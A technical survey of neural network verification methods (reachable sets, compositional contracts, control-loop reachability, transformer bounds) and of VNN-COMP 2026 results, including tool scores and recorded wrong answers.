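This approach can also be extended to approximate the backward reachable set, which contains all the inputs that lead to a chosen set of outputs. An outer approximation contains the whole set, so no input outside it can produce those outputs. An inner approximation contains only inputs that are certain to produce them.

Suppose A's score in the small network is 1.5 instead of 2.6, so that B can win. Since h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2, B can reach 1.5 only if x1 ≥ −0.5. This condition gives an outer approximation of the set of inputs where B reaches 1.5. Since h1 + h2 ≥ z1 + z2 = 2·x1, B always reaches 1.5 if x1 ≥ 0.75, which gives an inner approximation. The true set consists of the inner approximation and two small adjacent triangles. One has corners at (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), and the other is its mirror image with x2 negative. The inner approximation covers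 89% of the true set, but the true set fills only 19% of the outer approximation. Splitting the undecided inputs would improve both approximations.

For ReLU networks, INVPROP computes outer approximations, while PREMAP computes inner or outer ones in separate runs. *BernBRS* computes both at once for networks with Bernstein activations. It bounds the outputs, works backwards through the layers to narrow each neuron's limits to values that could still lead to the chosen outputs, and then splits whatever remains undecided. In 859 trials on random two-input networks, checking both approximations against a fine grid of inputs found no errors.

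The image tests show that input splitting works poorly when a network has many inputs. On classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters, *BernBRS* made about 400 splits per run, and its inner approximations covered between 2 and 85% of the true set on average, depending on the network. A comparison method that only halved inputs made a median of 4,095 splits in a similar time. It found no inner approximation in any of 108 runs, and in 105 of them its outer approximation was still the whole box. The researchers did their own adaptation of this method to Bernstein networks, and they did not compare *BernBRS* with INVPROP or PREMAP.

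The researchers also used the method to find words that can replace a given word in a sentence without changing a sentiment classifier's prediction. They trained a Bernstein network to imitate the last part of TinyBERT, a small language model, and computed inner approximations for 43 sentences. The method certified 6,320 of 6,321 candidate words for the Bernstein network. When the researchers tested all 6,321 on TinyBERT itself, its predictions did not change, but the certificates do not cover TinyBERT.

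## Can a network be cut into parts that are checked separately?

A layered network is a chain of functions, so a verifier can cut it between two layers and check each part separately. Each part is a smaller problem and needs less memory. If a developer retrains only the last layers, everything already proved about the earlier ones still holds and can be reused. Cutting the network loses precision, because the proof for the later layers can use only what has been proved about the values at the cut.

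Suppose a verifier cuts the two-input network just after its ReLUs. The front part computes h1 and h2 from the inputs, and the back part computes the margin, 2.6 − (h1 + h2). If the verifier checks the back part using only the fact that h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2, it must allow for a sum of 4, so the lower bound on the margin is −1.4. If it also has a proof from the front part that h1 + h2 is at most 2, the lower bound rises to 2.6 − 2 = 0.6.

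Such a fact is called a contract. The verifier proves it for the front part and assumes it for the back part. The box in this example cannot be made smaller and still contain all the pairs (h1, h2). Moving the cut to just after the sum would help, because only one number would cross it and the interval from 0 to 2 gives that number's range exactly. But the front part would contain almost the whole network.

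### Bounding several layers by their slopes

Plain interval arithmetic cuts the network after every layer and passes a box across each cut. Pierre-Jean Meyer's method in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* also passes boxes, but it can bound several layers in one step. It uses the fact that a function that never decreases in any of its inputs reaches its minimum and maximum over a box at two opposite corners. Few networks have this property, so the method adds a correction for slopes that may have the wrong sign.

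Let f be one output of a group of layers, and suppose its derivative with respect to an input x lies between d_low and d_high throughout the box. Each input then gets an end of its range and a correction e:

```
if d_low + d_high ≥ 0:   high end = upper limit of x,   e = max(0, -d_low)
otherwise:               high end = lower limit of x,   e = max(0, d_high)

upper limit of f = f(all inputs at their high ends) + sum of e·width
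lower limit of f = f(all inputs at the other ends)  - sum of e·width
```

The correction works because, when the high end is the upper limit, adding e·x to f gives a function that never decreases in x, so it is largest at the upper limit of x. Removing the added term changes the result by at most e times the width of the range.

To bound the derivatives, the method computes an interval for each neuron's weighted sum, then finds the smallest and largest slope of the activation on that interval. The chain rule then gives the derivatives of the whole group as a product of the weight matrices and these slope intervals.

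For example, if the small network uses sigmoids instead of ReLUs, both weighted sums lie between −2 and 2, where the sigmoids' slopes s1 and s2 are between 0.105 and 0.25. The derivative of the two neurons' sum with respect to x1 is s1 + s2, which is always positive. With respect to x2 it is s1 − s2, which lies between −0.145 and 0.145. At the corner (1, 1) the sum is 1.381, and the correction for x2 is 0.145 · 2 = 0.290, so the upper limit is 1.671. Plain intervals give 1.762, and the true maximum is 1.462. With ReLUs, the slopes range from 0 to 1, the correction grows to 2, and the upper limit is 4, the same as from plain intervals.

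The method needs only limits on the slope, so it can handle any activation that has a Lipschitz constant. For most activations, the slope falls to a lowest value, rises to a highest value and then falls again, though some of these stages may be missing. The limits on an interval are therefore easy to find by checking the slope at the two ends and at any turning point inside. For Swish, the slope is lowest at −2.3994 and highest at 2.3994, so on [−3, 0] it ranges from about −0.1 to 0.5. To add a new activation, a user supplies the function, its derivative and the points where the slope is lowest and highest. The only two common exceptions Meyer found are the step function, which jumps, and the Gaussian, which needs a small change to the rule.

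### Every possible cut at once

Applying the corner rule to the whole network preserves how the outputs depend on the inputs, but the derivative intervals widen with every matrix product, which makes the corrections large. Applying it to one layer at a time keeps these intervals tight but loses the dependency between neurons at each cut. Which effect is worse depends on the network and the input region, and nobody can tell in advance.

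Meyer therefore applies the rule to every run of consecutive layers. This gives each layer one box for every possible starting point. All of these boxes contain the layer's true outputs, so their intersection does too, and the method uses it as the starting box for later layers. The final box is at least as tight as any the corner rule can give, whatever the choice of cuts. A run is determined by its first and last layers, so a network with L layers has L(L + 1)/2 runs, which is 21 for six layers and 78 for twelve.

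In experiments on three MNIST networks with ReLUs, the output bounds were 10 to 1,000 times tighter than those from plain intervals. They were at least as tight as CROWN's for 70% of images on the network with two hidden layers, 54% with four and 16% with six. Computing them took 15 to 69 seconds per image, compared with 0.8 to 10 for CROWN.

On an MNIST network with sigmoids, CROWN and VeriNet returned no bounds for any image. This is weak evidence of how well those methods work, because Meyer had rewritten all the tools in Matlab, and the failure came from a numerical overflow when computing tangents to very flat parts of the sigmoid curve.

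On 1,000 larger networks with random weights, the method never gave strictly tighter bounds than plain intervals with any of the four activations tested, and plain intervals were about 2,000 times as fast. With the ELU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU, the method gave tighter bounds than VeriNet on 79% of the networks, but plain intervals had the same advantage over VeriNet.

### Guessing a contract and repairing it

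Large networks raise a more basic problem, which is that a verifier can run out of memory before it returns any bound. Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, address this with a tool called CoVeNN, which cuts the network and passes each part to an existing verifier. Assume-guarantee reasoning has a history of more than forty years in the verification of other complex systems. For two parts, the rule is:

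```
if the inputs satisfy A, the front part's outputs satisfy C      (proved)
if its inputs satisfy C, the back part's outputs satisfy G       (proved)
therefore: if the inputs satisfy A, the network's outputs satisfy G
```

CoVeNN chooses the cuts automatically. It gives priority to cuts where few numbers pass between layers, for the reason seen in the small network, and to cuts late in the network. It also makes each part as large as the underlying verifier can handle, so few cuts are needed.

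The contracts are boxes. CoVeNN first computes a coarse box for each cut in turn and checks whether the last one is enough to prove the property. If not, it tries to tighten the boxes. Duong and colleagues illustrate this with a small network cut in two, where the numbers crossing the cut are n1 and n2:

| Step | Range of n1 | Range of n2 | True of the front part? | Enough for the back part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
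| Coarse bounds | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | Proved | No |
| Extremes found by search | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 | No | – |
| Guess in between | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 | Not proved | – |
| Repaired guess | −4 to 4 | −7 to 7 | Proved | Yes |

The search follows the gradient of the front part to find inputs with very low or very high outputs. It can miss the true extremes, so a contract that fits its results exactly is probably false, and CoVeNN guesses a wider one. If the verifier fails to prove the guess, CoVeNN repairs it with the bounds computed during the attempt. For the claim n1 ≥ −3, the verifier could prove only that n1 + 3 ≥ −1, which means n1 ≥ −4. The repaired contract uses this proven bound, so it needs no further check.

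In each round, CoVeNN tightens only the widest neuron ranges, because every claim takes time to check. It solved 83 problems with 64 neurons per round and 95 with 128. With 256, it ran out of time more often and solved 91 or 92.

### What the cuts gained

The tests used two kinds of network. The ResNets are image classifiers built from residual blocks, groups of layers that add their input back to their output. The autoencoders compress an image to a small code and reconstruct it, and the property is that small changes to the image leave the reconstruction close to the original. Each network had 20 properties, with a limit of one hour per property and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. The table shows how many the verifier NeuralSAT proved alone and within CoVeNN:

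| Network | Layers | Neurons | NeuralSAT alone | With cuts, no repair | With cuts and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, base | 20 | 43,000 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| ResNet, 6 blocks | 20 | 283,000 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet, 12 blocks | 38 | 627,000 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet, 18 blocks | 56 | 700,000 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
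| ResNet, 36 blocks | 110 | 1,032,000 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Total of 140 | | | 14 | 45 | 95 |

Two or three parts were enough even for the largest network. On the smallest ResNet, CoVeNN made no cut, so its result matches NeuralSAT's. On the ResNet with 18 blocks, repairs doubled the number of proofs, although they tightened only about 6% of the neurons at the cuts and narrowed those neurons' ranges by only about 5%. With α,β-CROWN as the underlying verifier, CoVeNN proved 59 properties, compared with 11 for α,β-CROWN alone. Most of the gap to NeuralSAT came from the autoencoders, which contain a type of layer that several of α,β-CROWN's optimisations do not support.

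Duong and colleagues looked for networks that existing tools could not handle, so the totals mainly reflect what happens when memory runs out. The two verifiers also failed in ordinary memory, where either the operating system stopped them or a single pass took more than half an hour.

CoVeNN can't report a violation. If the back part fails on some values the contract allows, CoVeNN returns "unknown", because the front part may never produce those values, just as no input to the small network gives h1 = h2 = 2. It returned "unknown" for 45 of the 140 properties. Box contracts don't restrict the activation function, but they can't express a fact such as h1 + h2 ≤ 2, even after repair.

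### The network inside a control loop

When a network controls a physical system, the obvious place to cut is between the two. The network takes the system's state, such as its position and speed, as input and outputs a control signal. The signal changes the state, which becomes the network's next input. The system must typically reach a target region by a given time and never enter an unsafe one.

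Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, show how much this cut can lose, even with a simple linear controller u in place of the network:

```
rate of change of x1 = -2·x1 + x2
rate of change of x2 = x1 - 2·x2 + u
u = -3·x1 - 3·x2
```

The task is to find a box that the system never leaves. Let x2 lie between −1 and 1, and x1 between −a and a:

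| What the analysis uses about the controller | Values of a for which it can prove the box safe |
|---|---|
| Its output range over the whole box | None |
| Its output range on each side of the box | 0.5 to 1.25 |
| Its formula | 0.5 to 2.5 |

At the state (0, 1), the controller outputs −3 and pushes x2 down. But its range over the whole box also includes 3, its output at (0, −1). An analysis that uses only this range must allow an output of 3 at (0, 1), where x2 would then rise at a rate of 1 and leave the box. Using a separate range for each side of the box removes this error. But on the side x2 = 1, the analysis still treats the x1 in the physical system and the −3·x1 in the controller as unrelated, so it bounds the rate of x2 by 4a − 5, when the true maximum is 2a − 5.

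ReachMM, a tool by Jafarpour and colleagues, tracks a moving box that always contains the state. A state can leave the box only through one of its sides, so a variable's upper limit has to rise only as fast as the variable can grow on the side where it equals that limit. The lower and upper limits of n variables form a new system with 2n variables, and a single simulation of it covers every possible starting state and disturbance. At each time step, CROWN computes bounds on the network's output. ReachMM can use these bounds as ranges on each side of the box, or combine CROWN's linear formulas with bounds on the physical system's derivatives so that related terms cancel. The guarantee holds for the exact solution of the new system, but the experiments approximate that solution in small time steps, which adds some numerical error.

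Boxes make this approach fast for systems with many variables. For a line of 50 vehicles with 200 state variables, in which a network steers only the leader, ReachMM took 2.4 seconds with ranges and 46 seconds with formulas. POLAR, a tool that tracks dependencies with polynomials, took 4,256 seconds on a slightly simplified version. These runs covered only 1.5 seconds of simulated time. In a standard set of control benchmarks, ReachMM verified three and failed on the rest, because the overestimation in its boxes builds up over long periods.

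The network can also stand in for another controller. Some safety controllers solve an optimisation problem at every moment, which makes their reachable sets slow to compute. In *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025) train a network to imitate such a controller and compute boxes for the loop that contains the network. They then enlarge each box by a bound on how far the two systems' paths can differ, because the original controller remains in use.

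*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) avoids the cut by placing the network and the physical system in one computational graph, with a copy of both for every time step. The method encloses the nonlinear physics between linear functions, as other verifiers do with activations, so linear bound propagation can run through the whole graph and keep the dependencies between time steps. If the bounds are too loose, branch and bound splits either the range of a state variable or a neuron. The paper reports significant improvements over earlier tools, but the graph grows with every time step.

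Contracts allow the two sides to use different kinds of proof. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed this and named finding suitable assumptions as the main challenge. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) uses the safety requirement for the whole system to derive a property that the network must satisfy. The verifier Marabou checks the network, and an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks proofs written with human guidance, handles the physical system. The specification language Vehicle translates the same property for both tools, so they cannot prove slightly different statements.

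For a network that processes camera images, even the property to verify is hard to write down. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) therefore separates the camera and its network from the controller and the physical system, for which established methods work well. Analyzing the controller and physical system yields the assumption that the vision network's outputs must satisfy for the whole system to be safe.

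## Which networks can be verified today, and at what cost?

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, runs many tools on the same problems with the same time limits, so its results are the best evidence of what verifiers can do in practice. In 2026, the leading tool solved 94% of the problems in the main track. That figure depends heavily on the choice of problems, many of which involve small networks, few inputs or tiny changes to an image.

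### How the competition works

An instance consists of one network, one property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The main track in 2026, which Ladner and colleagues call the regular track, had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which range from 20 seconds for small text classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for the largest image network. A tool that used all the time allowed would run for 132 hours. Ten of the 13 tools ran on a rented machine with a 24-gigabyte graphics processor, and the other three ran on one that cost the same but had more processor cores.

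Tools get no extra points for finishing faster within the time limit. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points scores 100, and the others score in proportion. All benchmarks therefore count equally in the final score. The number of solved instances depends more on large benchmarks such as safeNLP, which contributes 1,080 of the 3,373 instances.

| Tool | Score (at most 2,400) | Solved | Proved | Violated |
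|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN, which combines tuned linear bounds with splitting and cutting planes, got the full score on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. It left 209 instances unsolved, and 190 of these came from five benchmarks of image classifiers.

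Developers choose their tools' settings and can adapt them to each benchmark, so an ordinary user may get worse results. But some benchmarks leave out the easy cases. Those for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, datasets of small photographs in 100 and 200 classes, exclude every image that plain CROWN can prove robust. α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the CIFAR-100 instances and would solve a larger share of randomly chosen images.

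### What splitting adds

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple as a baseline. It first searches for a counterexample with a gradient attack. If that fails, it computes bounds with CROWN and then with α-CROWN. If the bounds are still too loose, it returns "unknown" rather than splitting the problem into smaller ones.

SuperSimple found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. An attack is therefore enough to refute most false properties, while most true ones in the competition need more than one round of bounding to prove. More than half of the instances SuperSimple solved came from safeNLP. On the other 23 benchmarks, it solved 32% of the instances, compared with 91% for α,β-CROWN.

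Splitting does not explain the whole gap, since α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes and, on smaller networks, a mixed-integer solver. The ACAS Xu networks give a clearer comparison because they are small and use only ReLUs. SuperSimple proved 54 of their 139 true properties, while several tools that split proved all 139. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, however, SuperSimple solved 149 of the 150 instances, so splitting could solve at most one more.

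### A verifier written with an AI coding tool

Vibecheck came second in its first competition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. They describe it as "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI model writes from a person's instructions. α,β-CROWN, by comparison, builds on a series of research papers that began with CROWN in 2018.

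The tool combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and tuned ReLU slopes, all of which other researchers had already published. Its developers say that only its branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors may be new. The result shows how quickly two people, one of them an experienced verifier developer, can now build a competitive program from known methods.

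Vibecheck solved 98% as many instances as α,β-CROWN and got the full score on 15 benchmarks. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. nnenum, an older tool from the same university, solved 1,378 instances, but it runs without a graphics processor and is designed for ReLU networks.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances in 2026, up from 2,575 in 2025, mainly because the main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24. On the 16 benchmarks common to both years, it solved 2,615 of 2,709 instances in 2026, compared with 2,575 of 2,699 in 2025. The 2025 figures come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

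| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN, 2025 → 2026 | PyRAT, 2025 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 129 → 160 | 86 → 119 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 175 → 177 | 103 → 110 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 125 → 123 | 83 → 70 |
| Database and streaming networks | 194 | 194 → 194 | 40 → 163 |
| Power grid | 69 | 63 → 68 | 39 → 40 |

Some benchmarks draw new instances each year, so small differences between years mean little. The gain on CIFAR-100 is too large to dismiss as an effect of new instances. PyRAT improved partly because it ran with a graphics processor in 2026, which it did not have in 2025.

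Other tools also caught up with the leader, α,β-CROWN. In 2025, it was the only tool to solve any of the 80 instances in a benchmark about the stability of a flying drone, but in 2026 Vibecheck solved all 80 as well. A second track in 2026 included benchmarks that use the new version of VNN-LIB, which allows one property to involve several networks. On one of these, built from ACAS Xu networks, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances and PyRAT solved 40.

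### Why the number of parameters is a poor guide

A network's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, meaning weights and biases. This number affects the time and memory needed to compute one set of bounds, but it does not determine how many times a verifier must split the problem, which often matters more.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by SuperSimple |
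|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 92 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 33 |
| Two-level lattices | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 0 |

Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any properties of the drone network, even though it has just 275 parameters. The controller has to keep the drone stable throughout a ring-shaped set of states, and a verifier has less than 30 seconds to prove that it does.

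The two-level lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, yet five tools solved every benchmark instance. The networks have only two inputs, so halving the input ranges works well. Many of their weights are also zero, because the benchmark packs several separate computations into ordinary fully connected layers.

Verifiers have become much faster on networks with few inputs, such as those in ACAS Xu. The original verification of the ACAS Xu properties took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

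VGGNet-16 is a standard image classifier and by far the largest network in the table. Its 18 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image. Changing one pixel affects only a few neurons in the first layers. All 18 properties were proved, but this does not show that the network is robust to ordinary changes across the whole image.

### Choosing the inputs and the size of the region

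A network can have many inputs even if the property to be verified allows only a few to vary. In a benchmark from Collins Aerospace, networks with 400 to 800 inputs predict the remaining life of an aircraft component. The robustness properties allow 2 to 16 of these inputs to vary by 5 to 40%. Seven tools solved all 62 instances.

Another way to reduce the number of inputs is to put an image generator in front of the network. One benchmark does this for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The four inputs are the aircraft's position across the taxiway, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The generator turns these into an image for the controller. Nine tools solved all 60 instances. The proofs cover only images the generator can produce, so they apply to a real camera only to the extent that the generator imitates it.

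Small regions also make proofs easier. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a network identifies an object in a room while the camera moves slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 instances, even though the networks have up to 7.4 million parameters and 5,376 inputs.

A larger region can also make a property false, and therefore easier to settle. A benchmark of traffic sign classifiers allows changes of 1 to 15 brightness steps. In 2026, no tool proved any of its 45 properties, but α,β-CROWN found 36 violations, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one. These networks round many intermediate values to −1 or 1. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient gives an attack little information, which probably explains the large differences between the tools.

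### Rewriting a network to make it harder

ReluSplitter is a tool that makes a network harder to verify without changing what it computes, by turning stable neurons into unstable ones. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron then always returns z, and the following formula gives the same output:

```
2 + ReLU(z - 2) - ReLU(2 - z)
```

Since z − 2 lies between −1 and 1, both new neurons are unstable. At z = 2, the triangle relaxation allows any output from 1.5 to 2.5, although the true output is 2. One split on the sign of z − 2 removes this error, but a verifier may need a similar split for every neuron rewritten this way.

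The 2026 benchmark contains 120 instances, some with their original networks and some with rewritten ones. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120, NeuralSAT solved 108, PyRAT 94 and SuperSimple 52. Rewriting a network makes it harder to verify without making it any less safe, and the best tools can handle this amount of added difficulty.

Another benchmark uses networks that encode logical formulas, much like those in the proof that verification is NP-complete. These networks have one hidden layer and at most 35,000 parameters. Four tools solved all 100 instances, which use formulas of up to 100 variables. PyRAT proved 39 of the 50 true properties, and NNV, which uses star sets, proved none.

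### The cost of a certified image classifier

Kaulen also proposed a benchmark of image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. The training method, MTL-IBP, combines a loss on adversarial examples with a loss computed from interval bounds. For each of the six networks, α,β-CROWN checked 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Dataset and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unfinished |
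|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Accuracy has improved much more since 2018 for small changes to the input than for larger ones. At ε = 2/255, the interval-trained network of Gowal and colleagues had an ordinary accuracy of 70.2% and a certified accuracy of 50.0%, and both figures have since risen by more than 13 points. At 8/255, ordinary accuracy has risen from 49.5% to 57.2%, but certified accuracy has risen only from 32.0% to 35.5%.

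The unfinished checks make it impossible to tell which of the first two networks is more robust. Depending on how many of the unfinished images are robust, the standard network's robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%, and the wide one's is between 60.3% and 74.6%. The wide network's worse result in the table may only mean that it is harder to verify.

Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks reached the 1,000-second limit, using about 35 days of computing without an answer. Ladner and colleagues cite Kaulen's warning that verification is becoming a major bottleneck for this kind of training, because a more robust network has little practical value if nobody can prove its robustness in reasonable time.

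Far fewer checks remained unfinished at the larger distance of 8/255, where many images have counterexamples, which an attack can often find quickly. Training for a larger distance also usually requires weighting interval bounds more heavily, which makes the remaining proofs easier. The networks trained for the smaller distance are more accurate but leave more cases undecided.

### The activation and the choice of tool

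Competition rankings can suggest that one tool is best for every network. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested this with 79 image classifiers and eight verifiers from around 2022, all with their default settings. The experiments took about one year of graphics processor time and 16 years of ordinary processor time. The table shows how many MNIST instances at least one tool of each kind solved, for changes of about three brightness steps:

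| Activation | Instances | Graphics processor tools | Ordinary processor tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2,500 | 2,308 | 1,913 |
| ReLU with max-pooling | 400 | 128 | 5 |
| Tanh | 600 | 319 | 556 |
| Sigmoid | 600 | 307 | 581 |

Max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values, were difficult for every tool. Tanh and sigmoid networks were difficult for the graphics processor tools, but VeriNet, which runs on an ordinary processor, handled the tanh networks well. On the CIFAR-10 networks, however, the ordinary processor tools solved no tanh or sigmoid instances, while the graphics processor tools solved 497 and 547 of 600, nearly all of them violations.

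The tools also solved different instances. Of the 2,308 instances on MNIST ReLU networks that at least one of the three GPU tools solved, all three solved only 948. A user with a difficult network may therefore gain more from trying a second tool than from running the first for longer.

These tools are several years old, and support for other functions has since improved. The networks in the competition's power grid benchmark contain sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines, and α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the benchmark's 69 instances in 2026.

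### Vision transformers

Transformers are the architecture behind current language models and many image classifiers. They process a sequence of tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image). An attention head computes a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. Softmax then turns these scores into weights that determine how much each token influences another.

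Attention is harder to bound than an ordinary layer because both lists depend on the input. For x and y between −1 and 1, the product x·y has these linear bounds:

```
-1 + c·(x + y)  ≤  x·y  ≤  1 + d·(x - y)        with c and d between -1 and 1
```

At x = y = 0, the bounds allow any value from −1 to 1, although the product is 0. No choice of c and d changes this. A single attention score adds up many such products, and the softmax inside an attention head needs its own bounds.

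As with activation functions, the bounds with the smallest average gap do not always give the best result. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces two families of tunable bounds for these products. The first uses tangents to quadratic bounds, and the second interpolates between known linear bounds. Both did better in robustness tests than an earlier method considered optimal by average gap.

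The transformers in VNN-COMP are small image classifiers with two or three layers that are about 60% accurate on CIFAR-10. They replace the usual layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with a simpler operation. The properties allow changes of one brightness step. Within 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 123 of 200 images and Vibecheck for 111.

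Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. This result needs confirmation because the benchmark excludes images for which an attack found a counterexample, which makes false proofs hard to detect. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

### Language models

Proofs about language models so far cover internal components or small attached classifiers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a zonotope-based method to the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The method certifies claims about attention patterns in the first two of the model's 12 layers under small changes to the numbers that represent the text. For changes within a distance of 0.001, it certified 47.9% of 480 claims about the second layer, while CROWN certified 0.2%. These certificates do not cover the text the model produces.

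*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) studies circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. For small transformers, a solver can check claims about a circuit. At the size of GPT-2, the products in attention remain the bottleneck, and the paper tests circuits' behaviour without proving claims about it. In one test, the circuit for matching brackets reproduced the model's behaviour exactly only when it kept all 144 attention heads, so isolating the circuit did not reduce the amount of attention. *ZonoGPT* (2026), by the developers of NeuralSAT, works towards representing sets of values in a way that suits large GPT models.

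Memory also limits the size of network that can be verified. Expressing 100,000 neurons as linear functions of 100,000 earlier ones takes 10 billion coefficients for the lower bounds alone. At four bytes each, these fill 40 gigabytes, while the graphics processor in the competition has 24. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques from the training of large models to divide the weights and coefficients among several processors. This helps when a single set of bounds doesn't fit in memory, but it doesn't make the bounds tighter.

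Text also makes it harder to choose an input region. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 sequences of 20 tokens, too many to list, and two sentences with the same meaning may share few words. The safeNLP benchmark rewrites a sentence in several ways, uses a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, and takes the smallest box that contains all the lists. The task is then to check whether a small classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. One of the benchmark's two classifiers recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot.

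α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 safeNLP instances, with 418 proofs and 662 violations. The proofs cover only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model in front of it. A new rewording of a sentence can fall outside the box, where the proof says nothing about it. The box also contains points that may correspond to no sentence at all, so some of the violations may never occur in practice.

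### The methods compared

The table compares the main methods on the two-input network, where a proof needs an upper limit below 2.6. Here k is the number of unstable neurons.

| Method | Upper limit on h1 + h2 | Cost | Activations | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 4 | About two runs of the network | Almost any | No |
| Linear bound propagation | 3 | About that of intervals times the number of neurons | Any with valid bounding lines | No |
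| Linear bounds with tuned slopes | 3 | Many repeated passes | Any with valid bounding lines | No |
| Zonotopes | 3 | Grows with the number of noise symbols | Any that fits between parallel lines | No |
| Approximate star sets | 3 | Linear programs for many neurons | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | No |
| Joint constraints and cutting planes | 2 | High unless limited to a few neurons | Mostly piecewise linear | No |
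| Semidefinite relaxation | 2.41 | Roughly the cube of the number of neurons | Mostly ReLU | No |
| Mixed-integer programming | 2 | Up to 2^k linear programs | Piecewise linear | Yes |
| Splitting the inputs | Approaches 2 | Can grow exponentially with the number of inputs | Almost any | Only for properties with some margin |
| Splitting the neurons | 2 | Up to 2^k sets of bounds | Any with valid bounding lines | Yes for ReLU, no for curved activations |

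## When can a verdict of "verified" be trusted?

A "verified" verdict can mislead for four reasons. The verifier may have a bug. Rounding errors may make its bounds slightly too narrow to contain the true values. The deployed network may compute different outputs from the mathematical network in the proof. And the proof covers only the stated property, which may leave out something that matters for safety.

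### Wrong answers in the competition

VNN-COMP penalises wrong answers heavily, but in 2026 the organisers still recorded 1,135 of them in the main track. The count by Ladner and colleagues combines wrong verdicts with reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample:

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
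| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three others |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on shifted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none.

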